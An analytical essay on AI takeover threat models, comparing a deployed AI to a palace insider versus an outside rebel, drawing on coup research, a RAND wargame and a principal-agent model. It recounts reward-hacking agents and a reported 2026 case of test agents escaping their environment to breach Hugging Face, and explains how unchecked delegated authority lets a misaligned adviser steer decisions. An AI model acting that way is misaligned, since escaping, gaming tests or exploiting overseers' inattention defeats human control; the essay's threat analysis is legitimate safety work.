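# Widely deployed AI as a partial incumbent: insider coup or outsider rebellion

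## Two ways to picture an AI taking power

An AI takeover is a hypothetical outcome in which AI systems hold decisive power and humans can no longer take it back. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) begins its history of worry about this outcome in 1965, when the mathematician Irving J. Good predicted a machine that would outdo people at every intellectual task and design better machines. Good thought this machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

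The AI systems of 2026 mostly work inside the companies and agencies that a takeover would have to overcome, where they write code, sort information and carry out decisions. Discussions of takeover often picture a revolt, with machines attacking human institutions from outside, but systems in this position look more like palace staff than rebels. Political scientists explain palace coups and rebellions quite differently.

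### Misaligned aims and the motive for power

A misaligned AI pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. This broad definition includes systems that nobody worries about. The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would qualify. Misaligned aims can arise when developers reward a stand-in for what they want. When researchers rewarded an agent for keeping down the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes, it put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Aims learned in training can also carry over badly to a new setting. An agent that had learned to open chests with keys collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful.

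Neither agent needed to be conscious to go wrong. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls it a common misconception that only a conscious AI could be dangerous, because training can produce strategic behaviour even if the system doesn't deliberate as a person does.

The claim that an AI with odd aims would seek power rests on what philosophers call instrumental convergence, the idea that some things help with almost any goal. Staying switched on is one, since a machine that has been turned off can't pursue its goal. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, lists other candidates, including resources, information and protection from having one's goals altered, and notes that most of these are forms of power. Thorstad sets out a six-step argument that Joe Carlsmith built on this idea. It holds that by 2070, building powerful AI agents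 will be possible and affordable. People will have strong incentives to build them. Aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. Some misaligned agents will seek power over humans in high-impact ways. This will grow into the disempowerment of all humanity, which would be an existential catastrophe. Since the third step concerns systems that people would choose to deploy, the dangerous system in Carlsmith's argument may well start out doing work that people gave it.

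Thorstad does not dispute that power is useful. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals too, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law also matter. Anyone who predicts catastrophe because power is useful must also show that a wide range of AI agents would pursue power even if doing so permanently disempowered humanity. Thorstad examines the leading arguments, informal and mathematical, and finds that none establishes this. That seems right as a criticism of the arguments, but it is less reassuring about what will happen, because Carlsmith's fourth step requires only that some misaligned systems behave this way, and people are deploying a great many systems.

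Tarsney's position is between the two. To model ignorance of what an agent wants, Tarsney draws its utility function (the numbers that rank possible outcomes for it) at random, with no outcome favoured in advance. A goal is then convergent, roughly, if an agent with such random preferences would more likely than not pursue it. Power passes this test in some form. If one course of action leaves open everything that another does and more besides, an agent will do at least as well by taking it, whatever it wants. But in most choices, each option leaves open some outcomes that the other rules out, so we can't say which gives more power without knowing what the agent wants. The theory therefore often predicts little. It predicts more for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, because an agent that can bring about any outcome can bring about the one it likes best. If Tarsney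 is right, an AI's position bears on its motive as well as its means, because the general argument applies better the closer the AI's job already brings it to decisive power.

Takeover is narrower than what policy researchers call loss of control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) uses that phrase for any situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Takeover covers only the failures that nobody can end, which excludes those an engineer can stop by shutting the system down.

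All this concerns why an AI might want power, with very little about how it would get it. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) assumes in its version of the argument that the system is capable of disempowering humanity, so the argument doesn't need to describe the position the system starts from. Anyone planning a defence does need such a description, and there are two quite different ones.

### The rebel: RAND's Robot Insurgency

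RAND, an American policy research institute, ran a two-hour exercise on the outsider version, called Robot Insurgency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs, which began in spring 2025 and used different players each time. The players acted as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, a senior body that advises the President, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 seats across the four runs, and analysts from RAND and other research organisations filled the rest. All the players in the last run had government experience.

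In the first turn, a huge cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power networks. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles. Intelligence reports describe similar attacks around the world, and nobody knows who is behind them. The players had to consider whom to blame, how to respond and how to prevent another attack. In the second turn, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, spread through digital systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. The agents have no known motive and don't communicate. The facilitator asked the players to review their earlier advice and say what they would do now.

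The players' response depended almost entirely on who was behind the attack. If China had launched it, they considered it an act of war that called for an assertive response, to forestall Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks before the agents spread further. The players saw these responses as mutually exclusive, because a government can hardly mobilise against China while seeking its close cooperation. They thought some measures were worth taking whoever was responsible, such as hardening critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles.

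The players also found that they lacked most of the tools they wanted. In every run they wanted to shut down infected machines selectively, but doubted that the government could do it. They didn't know which systems were most vulnerable, and any shutdown would depend on the companies that make and operate them, some of them abroad. They wanted to counterattack but weren't sure how; suggestions ranged from cutting off a single infected data centre to setting off electromagnetic pulse weapons. They had no quick way to analyse an unfamiliar AI model or trace its owner, and many observed that the people with the skills to do so work mostly in the private sector. They also wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care, a back channel to China, and rules of engagement for an enemy that exists in networks. Players in one run added that agents on this scale would probably have compromised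 the telecommunications system as well, so they would need another way to reach the people who had to carry out any plan.

RAND's tabletop exercise is a useful record of how informed people respond when told that the enemy is an AI. They isolate it, shut it off, hit back and look for allies, as they would against an invader. The exercise is evidence about its players, not a forecast of what AI agents will do, and its designers chose to emphasize loss of control. The agents in the scenario get into the water system by breaking in, since no one had deployed them to run it.

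One of the players' requests fits poorly with this picture. In every run, at least some of them argued that defending against AI-enabled attacks would require AI, and they wanted plans for developing and fielding it fast. Fielding it would put new AI systems in charge of the networks under attack. Smith and colleagues record no discussion of whether the defenders could trust those systems.

### The insider: Chile, 1973

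The other picture starts from a coup, an illegal attempt by people inside the state to remove its leaders. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) matches each of six catastrophic risks with a historical precedent. Its precedent for a sudden AI takeover is the overthrow of Salvador Allende, Chile's elected socialist president, on 11 September 1973.

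The vote for Popular Unity, Allende's governing coalition, rose from 36 per cent in 1970 to 44 per cent in the congressional elections of March 1973. Six months later the armed forces removed the government and ended 46 years of democratic rule. Allende's electoral support had given him little power to keep the military from defecting. The dictatorship that followed lasted 17 years, and reportedly tortured tens of thousands of people and killed thousands.

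Chin thinks the Chilean coup is relevant to AI because an established system can quickly lose control to a powerful actor with its own aims, and such a loss is hard to prevent and hard to reverse. Like a conspiracy of officers, an AI takeover might give few detectable signs beforehand, and if the AI gained power quickly, its opponents would have little time to prepare. Chin concedes that humans carried out the Chilean coup from start to finish, but argues that a sufficiently autonomous and misaligned AI could conceivably orchestrate something similar in future through remote coordination.

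The concession is fair, but a bigger gap is that Chin says almost nothing about what position the AI would hold before taking power. A surprise invasion can have the same speed, secrecy and permanence as a coup. The Chilean officers differed from invaders because, on 10 September, they already commanded the state's own troops and didn't need to coordinate anything from a distance. The scenario Chin maps for this risk comes from *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues. In it, a superintelligent AI creates bioweapons, builds drones and brings about human extinction, which is not how a general staff takes over a country.

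The missing feature appears elsewhere in the same paper, where Chin's precedent for a gradual loss of control is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. One very large sell order and the trading algorithms that reacted to it erased almost $1 trillion in US stock market value before prices rebounded, all in less than half an hour. The crash was fast, but markets had been handing their trading over to algorithms for years. Those algorithms had a position inside the institution but no intent to take it over, while the Chilean officers had both. A real insider picture of AI takeover has to combine the algorithms' position with the officers' intent, but Chin discusses the two under separate headings.

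### Guarding the perimeter or watching the staff

Defenders who expect a rebel harden networks, look for intruders and plan how to cut off whatever gets in. Those who expect an insider keep track of which permissions their own staff hold and who checks whose work. An incident in July 2026 shows how much this choice can matter. AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer, to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's own data. An internal monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

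The agents attacked Hugging Face from outside, but they were running on OpenAI's own computers at its request, so stronger defenses against outsiders would not have revealed them to OpenAI. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that they also compromised parts of the company's internal research infrastructure, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes earlier signs that the company missed or failed to act on. The agents were trying to do well on a test, not to take control of either firm, so the case is not evidence of a bid for power. It does show that the same agents can be outsiders to one institution and insiders to another.

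The difference also affects how much time defenders have. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if AI systems gain significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. An intruder has to acquire that control and may be detected while trying, but a deployed AI may have some of it from the start because the organization using it granted it. In what ways does a widely deployed AI already hold an insider's position, and how would that position help it if its aims were misaligned?

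## What separates a coup from a rebellion

Whether a deployed AI is more like a palace insider or a rebel depends on what separates a coup from a rebellion among humans. Scholars still disagree about this, partly because the word "coup" has changed meaning. *A Coup at the Capitol?* (Powell, Ben Hammou and colleagues, 2022) traces the word to the French scholar Gabriel Naudé, who in 1639 applied it to bold, unlawful acts that princes commit for the common good. One example was Louis XIII's military action in 1628 against the Huguenots, the French Protestants, at La Rochelle. Coups in this sense protected the ruler, but after the French Revolution people also used the word for attacks on rulers. During the Cold War, when armies were overthrowing governments across much of the world, many scholars reserved it for action by soldiers. Most recent definitions again include civilians, provided they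 hold a position in the state.

### What counts as a coup

Luttwak (2016), in the revised edition of his 1968 handbook *Coup d'État*, defines a coup as "the infiltration of a small but critical segment of the state apparatus", which the plotters then use to push the government out of its control of the rest. He assumes that the government won't let the plotters organise a mass movement and that they don't yet command large army units. But they can exploit the routine of a modern bureaucracy, in which officials carry out an order if it comes from the right source at the right level. Anyone who takes over a few of those sources can direct a much larger number of people, many of whom may not know that anything is wrong.

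Luttwak distinguishes a coup from a palace revolution. Where officials are the ruler's personal servants, seizing power means seizing the ruler, which only someone close to the throne, such as the commander of the palace guard, can do. Coup plotters work in the civil service, the armed forces and the police, which are part of the state but outside the government, so they may never have met the person they overthrow. By this narrow standard, the Chilean takeover of 1973 was not a typical coup, because the armed forces acted as a body. It was closer to what Luttwak calls a *pronunciamiento*, a takeover by the whole army in the name of its officer corps.

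Luttwak's definition explains how a coup works, but it is hard to use for counting coups because infiltration can't be observed in newspaper archives. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, compared the definitions behind 14 earlier studies and chose one that researchers can apply to recorded events. A coup attempt must be illegal and overt, it must come from the military or other elites within the state apparatus, and it must aim to unseat the sitting executive. General Anupong's blunt advice to the Thai prime minister to step down in 2008 does not count, because it was legal. Plots and rumours do not count because they are not overt, and governments sometimes invent them as an excuse for repression. The Tanzanian army drove Idi Amin out of Uganda in 1979, but this does not count because the army was foreign. The overthrow of Mosaddeq in Iran in 1953 does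 count, because Iranians carried it out, even though it would probably not have happened without the CIA.

Powell and Thyne set no minimum number of deaths, since most coups are bloodless. They also include attempts by civilians, because counting only soldiers' coups would miss some failures and make coups look more successful than they are. Civilian members of a government often start a coup alone, and the army decides later whether to back them. In 1962, for example, Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, failed because he couldn't win enough support in the military.

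Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* gives the broadest of the three definitions. It counts as a coup any forced removal of an authoritarian leader by a regime insider, who may belong to the leader's inner circle, the government or the forces of repression. Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 qualifies, although the party leadership carried it out without a military assault.

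All three definitions place the attackers inside the existing order, but they differ on what the attackers must do. The most useful definition for comparing humans with AI combines illegality and the attackers' position, from Powell and Thyne, with the method, from Luttwak. Under this definition, a coup is an illegal attempt by people inside the state apparatus to remove those who head it, using parts of that apparatus. Without the requirement to use parts of the apparatus, a minister who shot the president in a private quarrel would come close to meeting the definition. Powell and Thyne instead exclude such cases by requiring evidence of a wider conspiracy and an attempt to take over the government.

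### Rebellion and insurgency

A rebellion is an organised attempt to take power from outside the state apparatus. An insurgency is a rebellion that a weaker, irregular force fights against a stronger, regular one. In 2003, the political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin gave a standard definition of insurgency as a technology of conflict in which small, lightly armed bands wage guerrilla warfare from rural bases. Their definition covers how insurgents fight but not what they want. Luttwak defines insurgency by its aim, which is to set up a rival state structure rather than seize power within the existing one. By that definition, a movement that taxes villages and runs its own courts has already achieved part of its aim, even if it never takes the capital.

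Luttwak treats revolution separately, as something uncoordinated masses begin with the aim of changing the social and political order as well as the people in charge. A spontaneous rising therefore isn't yet a rebellion, but it may become one if somebody organises it.

Earlier researchers often counted rebellions and protests as coups. When Powell and Thyne checked other scholars' lists of coups, they found 153 entries that were rebel or insurgent fighting and 43 that were popular protests. One entry was the FMLN guerrillas' first major offensive in El Salvador in 1981, when they urged soldiers to defect. It was not a coup attempt because no part of the government helped them. The Center for Systemic Peace also excludes popular uprisings, social revolutions and opposition victories in civil wars from its coup data, even when they bring large changes in central authority.

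### Four tests

The definitions yield four tests for an attempt on power. The easiest to apply is the attackers' starting position. Coup-makers already work inside the state, while rebels must fight, bribe or sneak their way in. Rank matters less than access. Luttwak's plotters can be fairly junior, provided that they reach a position from which orders are issued. Attackers can also change position before the attempt begins. In the Chinese revolution of 1911, revolutionaries had outsiders' aims, but before they acted they had embedded themselves in the New Army, which belonged to the dynasty they wanted to overthrow.

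How attackers use the existing machinery is a better guide to what they will need. In a coup, they turn it to a new purpose. In 1977 South Korea, under American pressure to improve its defences against commandos from the North, merged three military security agencies into one command. Two years later an assassin killed President Park Chung Hee, and the head of the new command, a two-star general named Chun Doo Hwan, used it to seize power, although every three-star and four-star officer in the country outranked him. Chun didn't have to recruit an army or build an intelligence service, because the state had just built a unified one. Insurgents have to supply their own fighters, money and administration, and keep all of it running while the state tries to destroy it. The AI agents in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise were acquiring a base of this kind when they began to take over factories.

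Secrecy is a less clear distinction between the two. Every coup needs a hidden phase, because plotters must agree in advance on their roles and the posts they will hold afterwards. Luttwak considers this their greatest weakness, since the regime's spies can overhear those talks or join in. Once troops move, the coup is no longer secret, and the open phase often lasts only days. An insurgency may also begin in secret, and its fighters go on hiding among civilians, but the government usually knows for years that it has an insurgency. The relevant difference is how much of the contest remains after the defenders notice it, which is most of the war against insurgents but may be a single night against a coup.

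Coups and rebellions also differ, though less clearly, in whose support decides the outcome. A coup depends on the parts of the state that the plotters don't yet control, including the other regiments, the police, and the officials who must choose whether to obey the new orders. Luttwak observes that coups rarely succeed if the plotters use their guns much, and fail completely if the situation turns into civil war. Insurgents depend more on civilians, who can feed and hide them or report them. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz write in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies* that a coup takes a handful of people, while a revolt takes tens of thousands.

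Armed insiders can also decide a revolt. In December 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceauşescu called a rally in Bucharest, and the crowd of about 100,000 turned on him. He offered higher salaries, then ordered the security forces to clear the square. Protests spread across the country, the army refused to keep using force, and within three days Ceauşescu was under arrest. Svolik rightly treats this as a model case of a popular uprising, but the crowd won when the soldiers stopped obeying. The support test works best for identifying whom the attackers must win over first.

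### How often insiders and outsiders succeed

Svolik's data cover 316 authoritarian leaders who held office for at least a day between 1946 and 2008 and then lost it by unconstitutional means. The data exclude leaders who died naturally or left through regular procedures such as elections, votes by a ruling body and hereditary successions. Svolik could establish the cause of removal for 303 of the 316.

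| What ended the leader's rule | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Insiders remain the largest group even when leaders who lasted less than a year are excluded. Svolik concludes that scholars had focused too much on the conflict between dictators and the masses, and that sharing power with allies is a separate and often more dangerous problem for the dictator.

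The table lists only the dictators who fell and omits every coup and uprising that failed, so it gives insiders' share of removals but not their success rate. If insiders had made ten attempts for each popular uprising, their 205 removals, compared with 32 by uprisings, would mean that a given uprising was more likely to succeed than a given coup.

Powell and Thyne counted failed coups as well as successful ones, which makes it possible to calculate a success rate. They found 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 227, or 49.7 per cent, succeeded. They count an attempt as a success if the perpetrators seize power and hold it for at least seven days, so the Soviet hardliners who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days in August 1991 failed. Powell and Thyne admit that a week is somewhat arbitrary. The alternative was to ask whether the plotters had installed the government they wanted,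 but this is hard to determine because coup leaders nearly always say they want democracy.

The rate has hardly moved since. By 2023 the dataset contained 491 attempts, 245 of them successful. Powell and Thyne have tentatively added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026, and they expect substantial revisions to the whole list. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a registry at the University of Illinois, is broader. Its latest version lists 1,161 events from 1945 to early 2026: 472 realised coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. Coups succeeded 54 per cent of the time if one ignores the conspiracies, and 41 per cent if one includes them. Both figures are valid, but the second also counts plotters who never acted, and surely misses many whom nobody discovered.

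Rebels seem to succeed somewhat less often than coup plotters. Ben Connable and Martin Libicki of RAND examined 89 insurgencies for *How Insurgencies End* (2010). Governments had won 28, insurgents had won 26, 19 had ended in a mixed result, and 16 were ongoing. Insurgents had won outright in 36 per cent of those that had ended. The real rate for rebellions is probably lower, because lists of insurgencies generally leave out risings that the police crush before many people have died, whereas a coup attempt that collapses in an afternoon still counts as a failed coup. But some insurgents want a separate state or a share in government, and a mixed result may be quite a good one for them.

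The gap between success rates of one half and one third can't establish that an inside position causes success. Coup plotters can wait for a good moment and tend to act only when they think their chances are good, which is one reason their success rate is near one half. Officers who would almost certainly fail usually don't try, so they never enter the data. The figures do support the weaker claim that people with a position inside the state have often taken control of the rest of it without building an army of their own.

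Svolik's figures are also about dictatorships, where no court or election can settle a quarrel at the top. *Archigos*, a dataset of national leaders that includes democracies, offers a rough check. According to *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, coups account for more than half of the roughly 145 irregular exits in that dataset between 1945 and 2015. The pattern resembles Svolik's, but the total is less than half as large, so the two projects must define irregular exits differently. Plotters who remove a leader may also fail to keep power. Luttwak thinks that plotters could carry out a coup in the United Kingdom but would soon lose power, because the public and the bureaucracy would act to restore a legitimate government.

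The balance has also shifted over time from coups towards revolts. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz extended Svolik's data to 2012 and included all the ways autocrats leave office, such as elections and death. Military coups accounted for almost half of these exits in the 1960s and 1970s, but less than a tenth in the decade before 2012. The share of autocrats who left amid a revolt rose from 4 to 12 per cent after the Cold War and reached a quarter in 2010–2012. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz point to the decline of military regimes, to Western governments that suspend aid after coups, and to social media, which help protesters find one another.

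Those years include the Arab Spring, so the last figure may be a spike. Coups have since become common again in West Africa and the Sahel, with a dozen successful or failed attempts since 2021. Even so, anyone who uses the 68 per cent in Svolik's table to argue that insiders are the main threat is relying heavily on data from the Cold War.

### Weber on bureaucracy and revolution

In *Economy and Society*, published after his death in 1920, the sociologist Max Weber argued that coups take the place of revolutions in modern states because a developed bureaucracy makes revolution less and less possible. By revolution he meant the forcible creation of entirely new structures of authority. A bureaucracy makes this difficult because it controls the means of communication, which in Weber's time meant the telegraph, and because its internal organisation is so rational that neither rulers nor ruled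 can easily do without it. It is also impersonal, so it will work for whoever gains control of it, and an occupying army need only replace the top officials. Weber's example was France, which had changed rulers repeatedly since Napoleon while its administration stayed essentially the same.

Weber claimed that whoever won power would take over the old offices rather than build new ones. This is narrower than the slogan that coups have replaced revolutions, since he did not claim that crowds would stop overthrowing rulers. Svolik's table is consistent with Weber's claim but doesn't test it, because it records who removed a leader and not what happened to the ministries. The Russian and Chinese revolutions are hard cases for Weber's claim because both produced new structures of authority on an enormous scale, although the Bolsheviks kept many of the tsar's officials in their posts.

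Luttwak agrees with Weber that bureaucracy makes coups feasible, but adds that they are easiest where the bureaucracy is large and obeys mechanically. Coups are harder in very small states, where officials are too close to the leadership to be separated from it. They are also harder in the most advanced states, where the bureaucracy is sophisticated enough that officials use their own judgment and may refuse an order they consider improper.

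Luttwak's amendment applies to AI because an agency that has AI systems carry out its orders also gives them the discretion that protected it. A system that executes any properly formatted instruction would make the agency more like Luttwak's vulnerable middle group. A system that refuses improper instructions could preserve the protection against human plotters, but only while its judgement of what is improper can be trusted.

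### Hard cases

The tests apply only when somebody is trying to take power, and mutineers may not be. Powell and Thyne mention a group of Nepalese police who revolted against their officers over poor food. The police held a position inside the state and broke its rules, but they never challenged the prime minister. For OpenAI, the Hugging Face break-in was also closer to a mutiny than to a coup, since its agents disobeyed its limits without trying to take power. A mutiny can still become a coup if the mutineers find that nobody stops them. Mali's coup of March 2012 began as a mutiny in a barracks near the capital.

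A coup in support of a mass revolt both passes and fails the tests. The military scholar Nathan Toronto coined the word "coupvolution" for Egypt in 2011, where weeks of protest ended with President Hosni Mubarak's resignation and a council of generals in power. The protesters started outside the state and acted openly, while the generals started inside it and kept its machinery. The crowds could not make the army abandon Mubarak, but without them the generals would have had much less reason to do so. The political scientist Mark Beissinger estimates that about 12 per cent of revolutions since 1900 have taken this form.

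When an army removes a leader during mass protests, as in Egypt in 2011, the coup and the uprising are best treated as two attempts that happen together. The machinery test is then the best guide to what comes next. Egypt's army still had its chain of command when the crowds went home, and two years later it removed Mubarak's elected successor, Mohamed Morsi, again after mass protests. These cases also blur the line between insiders and uprisings in Svolik's table, which lists each fallen leader under a single heading no matter how many people helped remove him.

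The self-coup is the hardest case to classify. A leader who came to power legally uses illegal means to stay there or to gain much more power, typically by dissolving parliament or suspending the courts. By one estimate there were 148 attempts between 1946 and early 2021, 38 of them in democracies. In 1962 Khaled el-Azm became prime minister of Syria with a vote of confidence from the assembly, then quickly dissolved it and ruled by decree. A self-coup looks like a coup on all four tests, because the leader starts inside the state, uses its existing machinery, can prepare in secret, and depends on officials and soldiers to go along.

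Powell and Thyne removed 52 self-coups from the lists they inherited, because nobody was trying to unseat the executive. Other researchers include them. A 2013 definition by Peter Nardulli and colleagues, which Powell, Ben Hammou and colleagues reproduce, includes attempts to displace the highest authority in any branch of government, so an attack on parliament would qualify. The Cline Center codes the 6 January 2021 attack on the US Capitol as both an "auto-coup", its term for a self-coup, and a "dissident coup".

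Under the definition used here, a self-coup is not a coup, because the person leading the state stays in power. The four tests can't detect this, because they describe how the attackers operate, not whether they already rule. Khaled el-Azm was already the incumbent, and he used the powers of his office to get rid of the body that could have dismissed him.

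## What an incumbent is, and why a deployed AI is one only in part

An incumbent, such as el-Azm in Syria, is the actor that holds power and keeps it unless others take it away. Political scientists treat the damage incumbents do to democracies as a separate danger from coups. *Which Democracies Will Last?* (2014) counts breakdowns caused by incumbents separately from those caused by soldiers, and finds that the two risks change differently as a democracy ages.

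Being prime minister gave el-Azm several powers at once. An AI system that sorts a ministry's files is not an incumbent in the way he was, but it can have some of those powers without the others, as a clerk or a general can.

### Incumbents in elections, civil wars and autocracies

People who study elections call whoever won the last one the incumbent, but they disagree about what the winner gains. De Magalhães and Hirvonen (2026), in *Cross-country comparison of the Incumbency Advantage*, study individual members of 38 national legislatures. Their starting theory is that a candidate's vote depends on quality plus a bonus for already holding the seat, which might come from free postage, seniority or connections. Descamps, Marx and colleagues (2026), in *The Global Incumbency Advantage*, instead study who runs the country, and whether the winner is still in power, by whatever means, after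 the term should have ended. Six months after the term should have ended, parties that had narrowly won a national election were about 10 percentage points more likely to be in power than parties that had narrowly lost. The estimate is only weakly statistically significant, and the advantage was gone by three years after the term should have ended.

Descamps and colleagues count staying in power by "whatever means" because a national government, unlike a member of parliament, can rig the next election or postpone it. In the least democratic countries, 17 per cent of national elections were followed by a late election or none at all, against 2 per cent in the most democratic. De Magalhães and Hirvonen point out that national incumbents in Uganda and The Gambia have kept power for decades, while individual legislators get no electoral advantage from holding their seats. Those legislators are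 legally entitled to their seats but don't run the elections that decide who keeps them.

In studies of civil war, the incumbent is the government side, and the key question is how much of the country it can actually govern. Kalyvas (2006), in *The Logic of Violence in Civil War*, defines a zone of incumbent control as one where the government's troops and administrators can move safely day and night. Where insurgents can stop the government from collecting taxes or drafting young men, they are the sovereign in practice. Kalyvas calls sovereignty fragmented where both sides have limited control over the same ground. In the Vietnamese village of Hiep Hoa, for example, a rice farmer might attend a Communist rally at midnight and vote in a government election the next morning. The Vietcong would then report that 90 per cent of the villagers backed the revolution, while the government's village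 chief would report that more than 95 per cent had voted, nearly all of them for anti-Communists.

Kalyvas also observes that incumbents have one disadvantage in irregular war, because they wear uniforms while their opponents hide among civilians. In 1965 Peru spent more than $10 million to defeat about a hundred poorly armed guerrillas. A misaligned AI inside a government would have an advantage from each side, since it would work with the incumbent's own machinery and its aims would be as hard to identify as guerrillas among civilians.

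In theories of autocracy, an incumbent also has money and stays in power by default. *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2008) models a leader who depends on a small coalition of essential supporters, drawn from a larger group of people with some say in who rules. In each round a challenger tries to tempt a coalition member away, and the leader stays in power unless at least one member defects. The leader also controls the state's revenue, and the more of it is left after paying supporters, the safer the leader is.

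The challenger can match the leader's current payments but cannot match the leader's promise of future ones. A new ruler eventually rebuilds the coalition around personal favourites, and nobody knows in advance who they will be. If the coalition has 10 places and 1,000 people are eligible, a defector has a 1 per cent chance of a lasting place, while a loyal supporter of the present leader already has one.

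Incumbency in these three fields has five components:

- legal title, the recognised right to hold the post
- control over execution, meaning over how and whether people carry out decisions
- control of money and force
- survival by default, so that the incumbent stays if its opponents can't agree to remove it (models of divide and rule build on this)
- influence over who comes next, for instance by setting the date of an election or naming an heir.

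El-Azm had most of them, but it is possible to have some without the others. Acemoglu and Robinson (2008), in *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions*, model a country that reforms its political institutions, which changes who holds power in law. The reform gives an elite a reason to invest in other kinds of power, sometimes enough to offset the reform completely. The country may remain a democracy and still choose economic institutions that favour the elite.

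A partial incumbent is an actor with some of an incumbent's powers, such as control over how decisions are carried out, but not others, such as legal title. It must hold the powers it has through a position in the institution, so an intruder who merely gains access does not qualify.

### Formal and real authority

The five components leave out influence over the decision itself, which is the main thing an adviser has. The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) give the standard account of this influence in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. They define formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. They note that shareholders have limited control over their company's board, which top executives may dominate, and that those executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose.

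Their model has a principal, the person on whose behalf the work is done, and an agent who does it. Suppose the principal is a minister and the agent an adviser. The minister can approve one project or none. At first the projects look identical to both, and some are bad enough that neither would pick one at random. The minister's favourite project would be worth B to her. Her effort gives her a probability E of learning what every project is worth; otherwise she learns nothing. The adviser has a probability e of learning the same. The adviser then makes a recommendation and the minister decides.

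If the minister has learned the payoffs, which happens with probability E, she picks the project she prefers whatever the adviser recommends, so she has both formal and real authority. If only the adviser has learned them, which happens with probability (1 − E)e, the adviser recommends the project that suits the adviser best, and the minister approves it because she would probably do worse by guessing. She keeps formal authority because she can still refuse, but the adviser has real authority because the adviser has made the choice. If neither has learned the payoffs, they do nothing.

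If a minister studies most questions herself (E = 0.9) and has a mediocre adviser (e = 0.5), the adviser has real authority over 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, or 5 per cent, of the decisions. If a minister with the same legal powers has little time (E = 0.1) and an excellent adviser (e = 0.95), the adviser's share is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, or 85.5 per cent.

She can end up in the second one without being lazy. Before subtracting the cost of her own research, her expected payoff is EB + (1 − E)eαB. Here α (alpha) is the extent to which the two parties' interests coincide, measured as the fraction of B she gets, on average, when the adviser's favourite project goes ahead. In the simplest version, where only two projects are worth considering, α is the probability that both parties prefer the same one. If the minister learns the payoffs, she gains B but gives up the αeB she could have expected from approving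 whatever the adviser brought her, so staying informed is worth B(1 − αe) to her.

That value falls as the adviser improves, so a sensible minister with a better adviser will spend less time checking. With B = 1 and α = 0.9, the value is 0.55 when e = 0.5 and only 0.145 when e = 0.95. How much less she checks depends on the effort it takes. If the effort needed for each further increase in E is proportional to the level she has already reached, a minister who chose E = 0.9 with the mediocre adviser would choose about 0.24 with the excellent one. Without anyone having taken any powers from her, the excellent adviser would then have real authority over about 72 per cent of decisions.

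Lowering E to 0.1 takes something more, and Aghion and Tirole suggest several possibilities. A superior with many subordinates has less attention for each. A superior with a tight deadline investigates briefly or, if α is high enough, approves without investigating. Adding superiors doesn't reliably increase checking. When several superiors share the gains from good decisions, each has less reason to check, and total checking may fall.

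The minister may be quite happy with the result. Her payoff before counting the research falls by 8 per cent, from 0.945 in the first case to about 0.87 in the second, but she avoids nearly all the work.

The adviser's half of the model transfers badly to AI. Aghion and Tirole's adviser works harder when the minister interferes less, because research is wasted if she overrules it, and this is one of the main reasons they give for delegating. An AI system's e depends mostly on how capable its developers have made it and which files it can read. It can jump from one release to the next without the minister changing anything, and when it does, she has less reason to stay informed.

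### When the principal is wrong about α

The minister's choices in this model are reasonable if α really is 0.9. Aghion and Tirole take α as given, so they don't study a principal who gets it wrong, but their equations show how much she would lose. Suppose she believes α is 0.9 and sets E at 0.1, and her adviser has e = 0.95, but the true α is only 0.2. She expects a payoff of about 0.87 and gets 0.27. Staying informed was worth 0.81 to her, more than five times what she thought. Her mistake is also hard for her to notice, because she has stopped examining the projects that would reveal it.

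In the basic model α is always above zero, so approving a proposal unchecked is better on average than doing nothing. Aghion and Tirole mention in a footnote that α might sometimes be very negative, so that the agent's preferred choice would seriously harm the principal. This is the case that matters for a misaligned AI, and it reverses the effect of competence. If α is −2, E is 0.1 and the minister still approves what she hasn't checked, a mediocre adviser leaves her with −0.8 and an excellent one with about −1.6, because the better adviser finds a harmful project more often.

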